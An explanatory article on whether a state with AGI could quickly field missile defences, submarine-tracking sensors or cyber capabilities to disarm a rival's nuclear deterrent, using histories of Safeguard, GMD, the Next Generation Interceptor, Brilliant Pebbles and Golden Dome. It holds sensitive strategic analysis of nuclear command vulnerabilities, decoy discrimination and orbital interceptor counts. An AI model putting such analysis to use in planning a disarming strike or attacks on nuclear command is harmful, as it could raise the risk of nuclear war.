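# How long it would take to turn an AGI lead into working missile defenses and disarming weapons

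## What the argument about delay claims

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It works only if each side believes the other could still fire back after the worst attack it might suffer. Some writers on artificial intelligence doubt this will remain true. They argue that the first state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, could use it to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, or to shoot down the missiles that survive. A common reply, the argument from delay, is that the necessary satellites, interceptors and underwater sensors would take years to build, and that the rival would see the work under way and adapt.

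### Why a surviving force deters

A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons a state could still use after an enemy attacked it first. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed these forces in a March 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. They argued that striking first is suicidal as long as two nuclear powers can each inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack, so the size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive.

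States protect that part in different ways. The United States keeps nuclear missiles in hardened underground silos, on bombers and on ballistic missile submarines. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large vehicles that can move, hide and fire a ballistic missile.

Such a force greatly protects a weak state. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A nuclear-armed state can devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not stopped its nuclear programme. Fearon likens conventional conflict between great powers to a wrestling match,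 which size and strength tend to decide. He likens a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear use, so the side that cares more can outbid a richer opponent. An AGI leader with a vastly larger economy would still face this contest over risk unless it could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons or intercept them.

Lalwani lists three ways to do so. One is for the leader to destroy the rival's weapons before launch. Attacks on nuclear weapons rather than cities are called counterforce, and a disarming strike is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the enemy unable to retaliate in any way that matters. It requires hitting silos, submarines and mobile launchers at almost the same time. According to Winter-Levy, one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

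The leader could also cut the links between the rival's commanders and their weapons. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists the functions of a command system, including monitoring events and possible targets, deciding on nuclear use, and carrying out or halting a launch. If the leader disables enough of these functions, the rival may be unable to launch its missiles even if they are intact.

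The leader could instead intercept the missiles after launch. An interceptor is a missile or orbiting vehicle that destroys another missile or its warhead in flight. Most land-based missiles would take less than 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence must detect the launch, track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the real warheads among decoys, and hit them.

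These methods work best together, since good defences let an attacker tolerate a less thorough strike. Many academics hold that if even a tenth of a large arsenal gets through, the result is a catastrophe and talk of winning is meaningless. But US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader content to limit damage needs less equipment than one that insists on destroying every weapon, and could be ready sooner.

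### The comparison of clocks

Winter-Levy reduces the problem to two speeds. One is how fast, in calendar months or years, AI progress turns into military advantage. The other is how fast the threatened states adapt. Measuring either against real weapons programmes requires three intervals:

- the fielding lag, from having the AI capability to having a working, tested military system in the needed numbers;
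- the notice time, from the start of the buildup until the rival recognises what it is;
- the response time, which the rival needs, after noticing, to restore its ability to retaliate.

If the leader starts building as soon as it has the AI, the clocks start on the same day. It then gains a usable advantage only if

fielding lag < notice time + response time.

The right-hand side minus the fielding lag is the length of what Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability, the period when the leader's system works and the rival has not yet repaired its deterrent.

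A disarming strike needs many systems to work at once, so the leading state has to wait for the slowest essential one. Submarine trackers that are ready in year three achieve little if the interceptors for missiles that survive the strike arrive in year nine. The rival can choose among responses, so it only has to wait for the quickest adequate one.

The inequality simplifies the problem in two ways. It describes a single round, but the leader can counter the rival's response and start another round. It also leaves out that a leader must recognise its window in order to use it. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, expects decisive leads in the contest between hiding and finding nuclear forces to be short-lived and hard to judge while they last.

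### What fills the fielding lag

Seven stages lie between an AI capability and a usable weapon system, though a hurried government would overlap some of them:

- design, in which engineers settle what the system must do and how;
- prototype, the building of the first working examples;
- testing, including trials against countermeasures, which are cheap or quick ways of defeating a sensor or interceptor, such as decoys, netting or jamming;
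- factory building, with the tools and suppliers that a production line needs;
- production in the required numbers;
- deployment into orbit, into silos or out to sea;
- training of crews and commanders, with the exercises and changes of doctrine that go with it.

Fearon gives the example of a drone swarm. Even if AGI produces a brilliant idea for one, people still have to build factories, develop production processes and make innumerable small policy decisions. Making the finished drones useful to an army takes thousands more decisions. Many of these decisions set one part of an organisation against another, and a better design does not resolve those conflicts.

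AI would shorten some stages more than others. Design is mostly thinking, and so is a good part of testing. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the example of the star tracker, an instrument that tells a satellite which way it is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, and that expense is spread over a small number of units. Pimpale reasons that cheap machine labour would bring such prices down sharply. That is plausible, but lower prices would not necessarily mean faster production, since a factory that costs half as much may take just as long to build.

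An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A leader wants a system to expose its rival's mobile launchers. If it completes one stage at a time, it needs 72 months: 6 for design, 6 for a prototype, 12 for testing, 18 for factories, 18 for production, 6 for deployment and 6 for training. The rival notices after 24 months and needs another 36 to field enough decoys and extra launchers.

| Case | Fielding lag (months) | Notice time + response time (months) | Outcome |
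|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 72 | 24 + 36 = 60 | Rival is ready 12 months early |
| AI cuts design and prototype from 12 months to 2 | 62 | 24 + 36 = 60 | Rival is ready 2 months early |
| AI also halves testing and factory building | 47 | 24 + 36 = 60 | Leader has a 13-month window |
| AI shortens only design and prototype, but the leader hides the work for an extra year | 62 | 36 + 36 = 72 | Leader has a 10-month window |

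On these numbers, making engineering six times faster does not open a window, but modest savings in the physical stages do, as does another year of secrecy. Different figures would change the result, so the dispute depends heavily on how long actual programmes take.

### Who holds what

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, with reservations. They note that missile defences take years to develop and that a rival can respond with much simpler technology, such as netting over roads, decoy vehicles, or faster mobile launchers. But they accept that some states may not respond in time, leaving them vulnerable for a while, either because AI advances very quickly or because a government moves slowly. As an example, they cite Soviet submarines, which for part of the Cold War were easier for the US Navy to track than people commonly suppose. They also concede that a fast takeoff, a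 rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months, could change the calculation. Even then, they expect testing, doctrine and political approval to lag behind the technology, though Winter-Levy says it is impossible to know by how much.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues the contrary in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks it likely that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, would give its owner an advantage "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". In his account, better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He writes that a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance,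 and that in a rapid takeoff a lead of only months might be enough. He acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow this down.

In his scenario, a lead of years would leave time to build robot factories and large numbers of interceptors. A lead of months would depend on superhuman hacking, smaller drone swarms and new biological weapons, which could matter before the leader had deployed its AI widely. A long delay in fielding satellites and interceptors is therefore a strong objection to most of his scenario for nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one to the hacking. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts his worry in historical terms, arguing that military progress has always been slow enough for rivals to strengthen their retaliatory forces and that self-improving AI may end that.

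Pimpale's argument is about cost. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defence loses the spending race. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader might then buy interceptors for less than its rival pays for missiles, and a disarming strike would become realistic. If he is right, a rival can rely less on both the fielding lag and its own time to respond. A rival that notices early and builds more silos gains some years, but each new silo may cost it more than the leader spends to defeat it. Early warning would then only postpone the loss, unless the rival found a cheaper answer than silos. His evidence that costs will fall comes largely from the accounts of two launch companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending. Those figures show where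 AI could save money, but not how many months it could save.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) say they remain unsure about Aschenbrenner's claim. They observe that nuclear weapons are old, simple technology and that seawater limits what any sensor can detect about a submarine. They worry more about how a frightened state would protect itself. It might give more officers the authority to launch, or install a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. A weaker state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own soil.

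Some of these steps would need far less construction than a new fleet of submarines. A rival that responds quickly may therefore preserve deterrence but raise the risk of accidental war. Horowitz (2026) sees a similar pattern in the military use of AI, in which states are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation the more confident they are in their second strike. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that a state is less likely to attack pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond.

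### Either state could lead, and cyberattack is the exception

In much of this literature, the United States is the leader and China or Russia is the threatened rival, but the roles could be reversed. Aschenbrenner argues that China could stay competitive by stealing algorithms and by outbuilding the United States, since in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole American system has. Skill at building would help most in the factory and production stages. A Chinese disarming strike would not need to find mobile launchers, because the United States has none, but it would still have to deal with American submarines on patrol in the open ocean.

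Delay offers the least protection against cyberattack on command systems, whichever state leads. An intrusion needs little new hardware, so the attacker can skip factory building, mass production and much of deployment, which shortens the fielding lag. The victim may notice nothing until the attack begins. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way AI could affect nuclear command, and also the most uncertain.

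Nuclear states also keep several separate networks, some of them barely digital, and an attacker that stays inside one for long risks discovery. It also can't rehearse against the real target, since a rehearsal might look like the start of a war. Cutting a government off from its weapons may not prevent their use. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leadership died. Fearon adds that the loss of command links would probably be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back. To destroy the weapons, it would need to know where the submarines and mobile launchers were. That would require time to field new sensors, unless the attacker's existing forces and better analysis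 of data it already collects were enough.

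## Ground-based interceptors: Safeguard, the present US system and its replacement

The United States has started three programmes to defend its territory with ground-based interceptors against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range above 5,500 km. The first, Safeguard, entered service in 1975 and closed within a year. The second, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has been on alert since 2004 and has a little over 40 interceptors. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency is now developing a replacement missile, the Next Generation Interceptor.

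| | Safeguard | GMD | Next Generation Interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, from 1955 | Prototype development in the 1990s and eight intercept attempts | GMD's silos, radars and command network |
| Order or contract | September 1967 | December 2002 | 2021 |
| First interceptors ready | April 1975 | 2004 | Planned for 2030 |
| Time from order or contract | 7½ years | About 2 years | About 9 years |
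| First intercept of an ICBM-class target | August 1970 | May 2017 | None yet |

GMD was much faster than the other two because the agency put off most of its testing until the interceptors were in their silos.

### How a midcourse intercept works

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, gives the timings of a ballistic missile's flight. The engines burn for one to five minutes, which is the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for up to 20 minutes, the midcourse phase, and falls to its target in less than five. GMD attacks in midcourse, in five steps:

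1. Satellites detect the heat of the launch and alert the crews.
2. Radars on land and at sea track the missile, and computers predict where it will be some minutes later.
3. Crews fire several interceptors at the one missile, because they may not have time to see whether the first one hits.
4. Each interceptor's booster rocket carries a kill vehicle into space and releases it. The kill vehicle is a small craft with an infrared sensor and thrusters, but no explosive.
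5. The kill vehicle picks out the warhead from the objects flying with it and steers into its path. The collision destroys both.

The choice in the last step is the hardest part. A light balloon and a heavy warhead released together in space stay on nearly the same path until they re-enter the atmosphere, where drag slows the balloon far more. Until then, the defence has to judge each object by how it reflects radar, how brightly it glows in infrared and how it spins or tumbles. An attacker can change all of these, for example by heating a balloon or by putting the warhead inside one so that every object looks alike.

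In the early tests, the software compared each object with a file of predicted features. *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), which lists every intercept test up to 2014, points out that this method depends on knowing beforehand what the decoys will look like. Its publisher, the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a science advocacy group and a critic of the programme. Accidental debris can also disrupt tracking. In January 2010, lumps of unburned fuel from the target's rocket made the scene more complex than the engineers had expected, and the main tracking radar shut down.

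AI could improve this sorting only if the objects differ in some way that a sensor can measure, so part of the remedy is new hardware. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, told a House committee that the agency would launch two prototype satellites in 2029 to follow a missile and everything it releases from launch onwards (Collins, 2026). Seeing the decoys leave the missile could give the software clues that a kill vehicle would miss because it arrives later.

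### Safeguard, 1967 to 1976

Safeguard's designers avoided the need for a direct hit by putting nuclear warheads on their interceptors. The long-range Spartan was to attack incoming warheads in space. The short-range Sprint was to launch after the atmosphere had stripped away the lighter decoys, which left it only seconds to reach its target.

The Army had studied defences against long-range missiles since 1955, first as Nike-Zeus and later as Nike-X. In September 1967 it received the order to deploy a system based on Nike-X, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1969* (1973). The system, first named Sentinel, was meant mainly to protect American cities from a possible Chinese attack in the 1970s. In March 1969 President Nixon redirected it towards defending missile silos, under the name Safeguard, with twelve sites planned.

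The first 28 Sprints and 8 Spartans went on alert in North Dakota in April 1975. According to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977), the site became fully operational on 1 October, the target date set four years earlier. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, gives 28 September, three days early. The construction contract was the largest in the history of the Army Corps of Engineers up to that time, according to an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* article on the handover.

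The programme then ended for political reasons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union and a further agreement in 1974 reduced the permitted sites to one. In February 1976 Congress voted to stop deploying missiles at that site, and the Army removed them all within months.

Safeguard supports the argument from delay fairly well. The Army had already done twelve years of research and kept to its final schedule, yet it needed seven and a half years to get from the order to the first missiles on alert. It is weaker evidence about a modern interceptor, because Safeguard's engineers never had to make one object hit another in space.

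### GMD: fielded in two years and tested afterwards

Unlike Safeguard, GMD has to hit its target. Contractors developed the kill vehicle during the 1990s, and the first intercept attempt came in October 1999. By December 2002 prototypes had hit the target in five of eight attempts. In the eighth, on 11 December, the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster. Within days President George W. Bush announced that the system would enter service in 2004.

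The agency met that date without attempting another intercept. The next attempt came on 15 December 2004, when the first interceptors were already in their silos in Alaska, but a software error stopped the test interceptor from launching. Two months later, the test launch failed again because a support arm in the silo did not retract. An interceptor in its deployed form first flew in December 2005, more than a year after the first deployment, as Mostly Missile Defense's *GMD Flight Tests of Operationally-Configured Interceptors* (2012) notes. Such an interceptor first clearly destroyed a target in September 2007. The first test against an ICBM-class target took place on 30 May 2017 and succeeded, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *MDA Release* (2017).

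Skipping tests saved time, and so did starting with a prototype kill vehicle and existing early-warning radars that could be upgraded. The Secretary of Defense had also exempted the new agency from the Pentagon's usual process for setting requirements, as GAO explains.

The United States put interceptors on alert in 2004, two years after deciding to, and a state with AGI might start from a much better prototype. This counts against the argument from delay, but the United States was taking only a modest risk. Its interceptors were meant to stop a few North Korean missiles, and if they failed, the country would be no worse protected than before. A state planning a disarming strike would rely on its interceptors to protect its cities from the rival's surviving weapons, so it would want proof that they worked. GMD took almost five years from the order to its first clear kill in deployed form,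 and more than fourteen to its first test against an ICBM-class target.

The agency repeated the practice with its second kill vehicle, the CE-II. A 2006 plan called for a first intercept test in late 2007 and deployment a few months later. A guidance component failed ground tests, which delayed the intercept test to January 2010, but the agency began deployment in October 2008 anyway. The January 2010 test failed, and so did a repeat in December 2010. By then ten of the new interceptors were in silos. The agency stopped deliveries for three and a half years, until a successful intercept in June 2014. According to GAO, demonstrating the new kill vehicle and repairing those already built cost at least $1.98 billion in total.

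### The test record

The agency made 20 intercept attempts with GMD from October 1999 to December 2023. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts 11 that destroyed the target. The agency counts 12, because it includes a September 2006 test in which the kill vehicle struck the warhead a glancing blow. The Pentagon's chief tester told Congress in 2012 that the blow would not have destroyed the warhead.

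| Attempts | Number | Target destroyed (Union's scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, 1999–2005 | 10 | 5 |
| Deployed form, 2006–2013 | 6 | 2 |
| Deployed form, 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 |

Recent results are better than the overall record, but they come from only four tests. The Missile Defense Agency also reports 92 hits in 112 attempts, but that count includes Patriot, THAAD and Aegis, which defend against shorter-range missiles.

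Test conditions were easier than those in a war would be. In the first five tests, the decoy was a balloon much larger than the warhead and much brighter in infrared, so the sensor could readily tell them apart. In one of those tests, the kill vehicle had trouble finding the warhead and used the balloon to locate it. By 2016, only one interceptor in its deployed configuration had hit a target accompanied by decoys. Nobody had tested GMD against two missiles at once, and the only night test had failed before the kill vehicle could search for its target. In every other test, the sun lit the target, making it easier to see.

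Later tests filled some of these gaps. The system's first salvo test, in March 2019, fired two interceptors at one ICBM-class target and hit it, according to a photo caption in Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*. The December 2023 test included countermeasures, but its target was an intermediate-range missile, according to The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*. The agency has classified the details of its decoys since 2002, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the decoys were to tell from the warhead. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, described GMD as a very limited system against a small North Korean attack.

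Slow testing has been as much of a problem as the test results. In 2001 the agency planned four intercept tests a year for five years, but it had carried out only seven by the end of 2006. Since then it has averaged one every 1.73 years, by GAO's count. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recorded no interceptor flights in fiscal year 2015.

Patrick O'Reilly, the agency's director in 2012, defended the slow pace of testing by arguing that more than one test a year would leave too little time for analysis. The chief tester agreed, citing more than a terabyte of data from each test. But in 2001 the programme's manager had said the analysis took about 45 days. The ship-based Aegis system, which also destroys missiles by collision in space, made five successful intercepts in under eight months of 2013. GMD tests are more complex and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so money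 and preparation probably explain more of the difference in pace than data analysis does. Collins now plans test opportunities at least every quarter, though these cover the whole missile defence system, not just GMD.

### The replacement

The agency first tried to improve on GMD's kill vehicles with the Redesigned Kill Vehicle. It planned to test the new vehicle against targets in 2019 and 2020 but cancelled it in August 2019 (Defense News, *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says*, 2024). The Pentagon said at the time that the design had technical problems that were either impossible or too expensive to fix.

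The Next Generation Interceptor followed. It will carry several kill vehicles, so one launch can engage more than one object. This is partly an answer to decoys, since a defence that can't distinguish the warhead from decoys can try to hit several objects.

The new interceptor's schedule was ambitious. In 2019 the agency estimated that it would need eight and a half years from contract to first flight test. A study that year of 38 comparable programmes, including satellites and kill vehicles, found an average of about seven years to first launch or intercept. The Pentagon nevertheless adopted a plan of about six years, with financial incentives for the contractors to work faster.

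Two teams won contracts in 2021. In April 2024 the agency chose Lockheed Martin, a year and a half sooner than planned. Collins called the early choice a funding decision, according to Defense News's *Reduced funding slows MDA's hypersonic interceptor development* (2025). By the spring of 2025 the programme was 18 months late. Trimble's *MDA Admits To 18-Month Delay For MIRV-Killing Interceptor Program* attributes the delay to a new solid rocket motor and disrupted supplies, while Defense Daily's *MDA Director Says NGI On Track To Close Design Phase This Year* links it to the early choice of contractor. Both explanations could be true, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

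In August 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that it had successfully fired the second-stage motor. Defense One's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* reports that the company expected to pass its critical design review, which closes the design phase, by the end of 2026 and to field interceptors by 2030, against an original target of 2028. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, puts the first flight test in 2029, about eight years after the contracts and close to the estimate the Pentagon set aside in favour of a faster plan.

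The replacement interceptor may not be fielded until after 2030. According to GAO, production and fielding depend on three successful intercept tests within two years, and GMD has never had more than two in such a period. The Missile Defense Agency could relax that condition and field the interceptor with less proof that it works, as it did with GMD in 2004.

### Which delays AI could shorten

| Delay | Length | Cause | What better AI engineering might save |
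|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard's other eleven sites | Never completed | Politics: treaty limits and Congress | Nothing |
| First CE-II intercept test | About 2 years | Design: guidance component failed ground tests | Part of the redesign |
| From that test to a CE-II success | Almost 4½ years | A manufacturing fault, then a design error | Much of the diagnosis, less of the rebuilding and retesting |
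| GMD flight tests, 2006–2009 | Three tests in 30 months, not eight | Hardware faults, failed targets and no spare parts | Planning and some fault-finding |
| Redesigned Kill Vehicle | Several years' work lost | Design | Possibly most of it, by finding the flaws earlier |
| Next Generation Interceptor | 18 months | Rocket motor, supplies and a funding decision | Part of the motor development |

The CE-II kill vehicle had a design error. When its thrusters fired, they shook the unit that senses its motion, which threw off its aim. The effect first appeared in a prototype test in 2001, and engineers had evidence of it from nine tests by the end of 2010. At first they blamed electromagnetic interference. An AI system that examined the data from all nine tests might well have suggested vibration years earlier. But existing laboratories could not reproduce vibrations at such high frequencies,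 so Boeing had to build a new test rig to help confirm the cause. The agency then had to modify the kill vehicle and fly it again.

Automated inspection might also have prevented the failure of January 2010, when workers left out a lockwire, a small wire that keeps a part from working loose. Other faults would be harder to catch. After a failed test in 2013, the agency blamed a leaking battery, but engineers could not reproduce the fault on the ground, and another Pentagon test office doubted the explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that simulations cannot reveal failure modes nobody has yet encountered. That may be too strong for very capable AI, which could propose many possible failures for engineers to check, but it would still need physical tests to find out which were real.

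The Next Generation Interceptor is a partial test of faster engineering. It is the agency's first programme run in a shared digital environment, where engineers model and test designs before making parts. Lockheed Martin (2026) claims that it now produces and validates designs in months rather than years. Even so, the programme is 18 months late. Collins told senators that as work moved into manufacturing, his engineers were finding problems with the motor, the sensors and the motion-sensing unit, the same kind of part that had failed in 2010. This is weak evidence about AGI, because digital design tools are far less capable, but it shows that faster design work can do little to reduce hardware delays.

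Extra money can also save time. GAO reports that the contractors bought multiple parts to protect the schedule, which raised costs, and officials doubted that they could keep spending more to save time. A state made much richer by AGI could keep spending this way, and would have less reason to drop a competing contractor early.

The programme's calendar allows nine years from the contracts to fielding, with nearly six of them leading up to the design review. If AI cut those six years to one, production and flight testing would still take three to four years at the present pace, for a total of roughly four to five. Some of the design work can't be shortened that much, because engineers need results from real motors before they can settle the design. In the August 2026 test, they fired a motor in a vacuum chamber to imitate conditions in space.

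A leader that also skipped the flight tests might have its first interceptors in little more than three years. AI could shorten that time further if it sped up manufacturing as well as design. The first force would be small, since the Pentagon's initial order is for 20 interceptors, far fewer than the warheads one missile submarine can carry. The total cost, including development and operation, is above $17 billion.

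## Interceptors in orbit: from Brilliant Pebbles to Golden Dome

Ground-based interceptors reach a missile's warheads only after the missile has released its decoys. An interceptor in orbit could strike earlier, in the boost phase, when the missile's burning engines make it easy to see and the warheads and decoys are still on board. One hit could then destroy them all. The United States worked on such a system, Brilliant Pebbles, from 1987 to 1993. It returned to the idea in 2025 with Golden Dome, but neither programme has shot down a missile.

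### Brilliant Pebbles

By 1960, a paper for Project Defender, a Pentagon survey of missile defence technology, had noted that a missile is most vulnerable and hardest to disguise while its engines burn. It also warned that a space-based defence would need many thousands of interceptors, only a small fraction of which would be in position at any moment (Baucom, *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, 2004).

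President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative revived the idea in the 1980s. In September 1987 his defense secretary approved a plan that included large "garage" satellites, each holding several interceptors. A single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and all its interceptors. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed instead that each interceptor orbit alone in a "life jacket", a shell that supplied power and communications. The interceptor would find and chase missiles using its own sensors and computer.

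Wood wanted to build Brilliant Pebbles largely from parts little more advanced than those in camcorders and scientific workstations. He considered roughly 7,000 interceptors reasonable, though the worst imaginable attack might require 100,000. He expected mass production to cut the price to as little as $100,000 per interceptor. By May 1989, other estimates ranged from $250,000 to $1 million.

General James Abrahamson, who had just retired as head of the Strategic Defense Initiative, recommended in February 1989 that the programme test Brilliant Pebbles within two years. He thought deployment could begin within five, at a total cost below $25 billion. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the design that summer and found no obvious technological obstacle, but worried about countermeasures, the performance of readily available parts, and whether commercial electronics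 would survive nearby nuclear explosions.

The first flight test of Brilliant Pebbles, on 25 August 1990, carried the sensors and computer but not a complete interceptor on a suborbital rocket. A separation bolt fired too early, and the engineers lost the data link 81 seconds into the flight. In March 1992 congressional auditors reported that claims about the system's effectiveness rested on computer simulations of 40 attack scenarios. The programme planned five years of tests to replace the assumptions in those simulations with data.

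The United States never finished the Brilliant Pebbles interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited space-based interceptors, and in 1991 Congress excluded Brilliant Pebbles from the initial plan for a national missile defence. According to GAO (1993), the Clinton administration declared the "end of the Star Wars era" in May 1993 and reduced the programme to technology research. A Department of Defense report says the cancellation ended the contractors' plans for flight, demonstration and integration tests in fiscal years 1994 and 1995.

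Nobody knows how long the programme would have taken, because politics stopped it. Henry Cooper, who ran the Strategic Defense Initiative from July 1990 and was one of the system's strongest supporters, later claimed that the first interceptors could have started operating as early as 1996 with full funding and no treaty. That would have been nine years after Wood first briefed Abrahamson.

The early design work went quickly. Wood gave that briefing in February 1987, and by the autumn he had hardware and a simulation to show. The programme ended before most of its testing and before any mass production.

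### Why so many interceptors must orbit

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so it cannot stay above a missile field. At any moment, most of a constellation is over oceans or other continents. The number of interceptors a defence needs therefore depends on how far each can fly before the missile's engines stop.

Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 km/s and has 120 seconds to reach its target. Its reach is

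4 km/s × 120 s = 480 km.

It can cover a circle of that radius. The Earth's radius is 6,371 km, so the circle's share of the Earth's surface is

(π × 480²) ÷ (4π × 6,371²) ≈ 1/700.

With about 700 interceptors spread evenly around the globe, an average of one would be within range of a given launch site. The area each interceptor can cover grows with the square of its flying time, so halving that time quadruples the number needed.

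The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a more detailed calculation for North Korean missiles. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. After the time needed to detect and track it, an interceptor would have about 220 seconds to fly. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, which leaves 120 seconds, as in the example above. If commanders want 30 seconds to decide whether to fire, the interceptor has 30 seconds less to fly.

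| Missile | Time to decide | Time to fly | Simple estimate, one missile | Society's estimate, one missile | Society's estimate, ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | None | 220 s | 210 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-15 | 30 s | 190 s | 280 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 | None | 120 s | 700 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Hwasong-18 | 30 s | 90 s | 1,250 | 3,600 | 36,000 |

The society's figures for one missile are roughly two to three times the simple estimates, partly because interceptors take time to accelerate. At 10 g, an interceptor needs about 41 seconds to reach 4 km/s, which shortens its reach by some 80 km and raises the example's figure from 700 to about 1,000.

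The tilt of the orbits brings the number back down to a little over 700, because interceptors in orbits inclined at 45 degrees stay between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, an area that covers only 71 percent of the Earth's surface. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the society's stricter requirement that at least one interceptor be in range at every moment, not just on average, which means that there is often more than one.

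A defence could reduce the number of satellites further by choosing orbits that reach just beyond the latitude of the intercept, because satellites spend more of their time near the northern and southern limits of their orbits. The society thinks this might halve the number at best, and would probably cut it by less, since missiles aimed at different parts of the United States must be hit at different latitudes. Russia's missile fields lie further north than North Korea's, so a defence against them would need steeper orbits, and the reduction would be smaller.

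The number of interceptors needed in orbit grows with the number of missiles launched together. If ten missiles launch at once from one area, the few interceptors then within range have to stop all ten. Replacements take about 200 seconds to orbit into range, so missiles launched at longer intervals require no extra interceptors. A rival can therefore strain the defence by firing its missiles together, which needs good communications but no new hardware.

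Putting more interceptors on each satellite does not widen coverage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* points out that when one interceptor is out of range, so are the others on the same satellite. Extra interceptors would still help against several missiles launched from one place, but they would also make each satellite a more valuable target, the weakness that led Wood to abandon the garage design.

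A faster interceptor would reach farther but need much more propellant. A 2003 study by the society found that 4 km/s gave the lowest total mass for its baseline system. A real constellation would need to be larger than the 2025 figures, because they also assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the system leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

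Defense One (2026) predicts that Russia, China and North Korea would respond to such a system by shortening their missiles' burn times. On the simple estimate, a missile that burned 30 seconds less than the Hwasong-18 would raise the requirement from 700 to 1,250. But developing and deploying a new missile takes years, so this response would probably come after a change in launch plans.

The Pentagon and some supporters have also discussed using orbiting interceptors in midcourse, where they would have perhaps 15 minutes to reach a target. At 4 km/s, an interceptor could fly 3,600 km in that time and cover about 1/13 of the Earth's surface, so 13 could replace 700.

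Midcourse interception makes decoys a problem again, and the defence has to hit each warhead separately. Against 200 warheads in flight at once, a midcourse constellation would need about 2,600 interceptors. If each warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the constellation would need 26,000. Software that reliably picked out the warheads would avoid that tenfold increase. AI may save the most hardware here, though orbiting interceptors would face the same sensor limits as GMD.

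### What Golden Dome has demonstrated

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a plan for defending the United States against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the programme now under consideration as more or less Brilliant Pebbles. Since 1993, the United States has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (in 2002) and private companies have made launches much cheaper.

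The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of the schedule. The Space Force is running a prize competition for orbiting interceptors, with four milestones and expected payments of $3.2 billion. In August 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, announced that 12 companies had passed the first milestone, which he described as settling the design and testing components. According to Bloomberg's sources, the ground tests involved passing data from sensors to interceptors and running propulsion systems, and the requirements differed between companies.

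Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. To pass the second milestone, a company must show that it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each company that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. Reaching a chosen point is much easier than hitting a missile that is still accelerating, so a successful flight would leave the hardest part untested.

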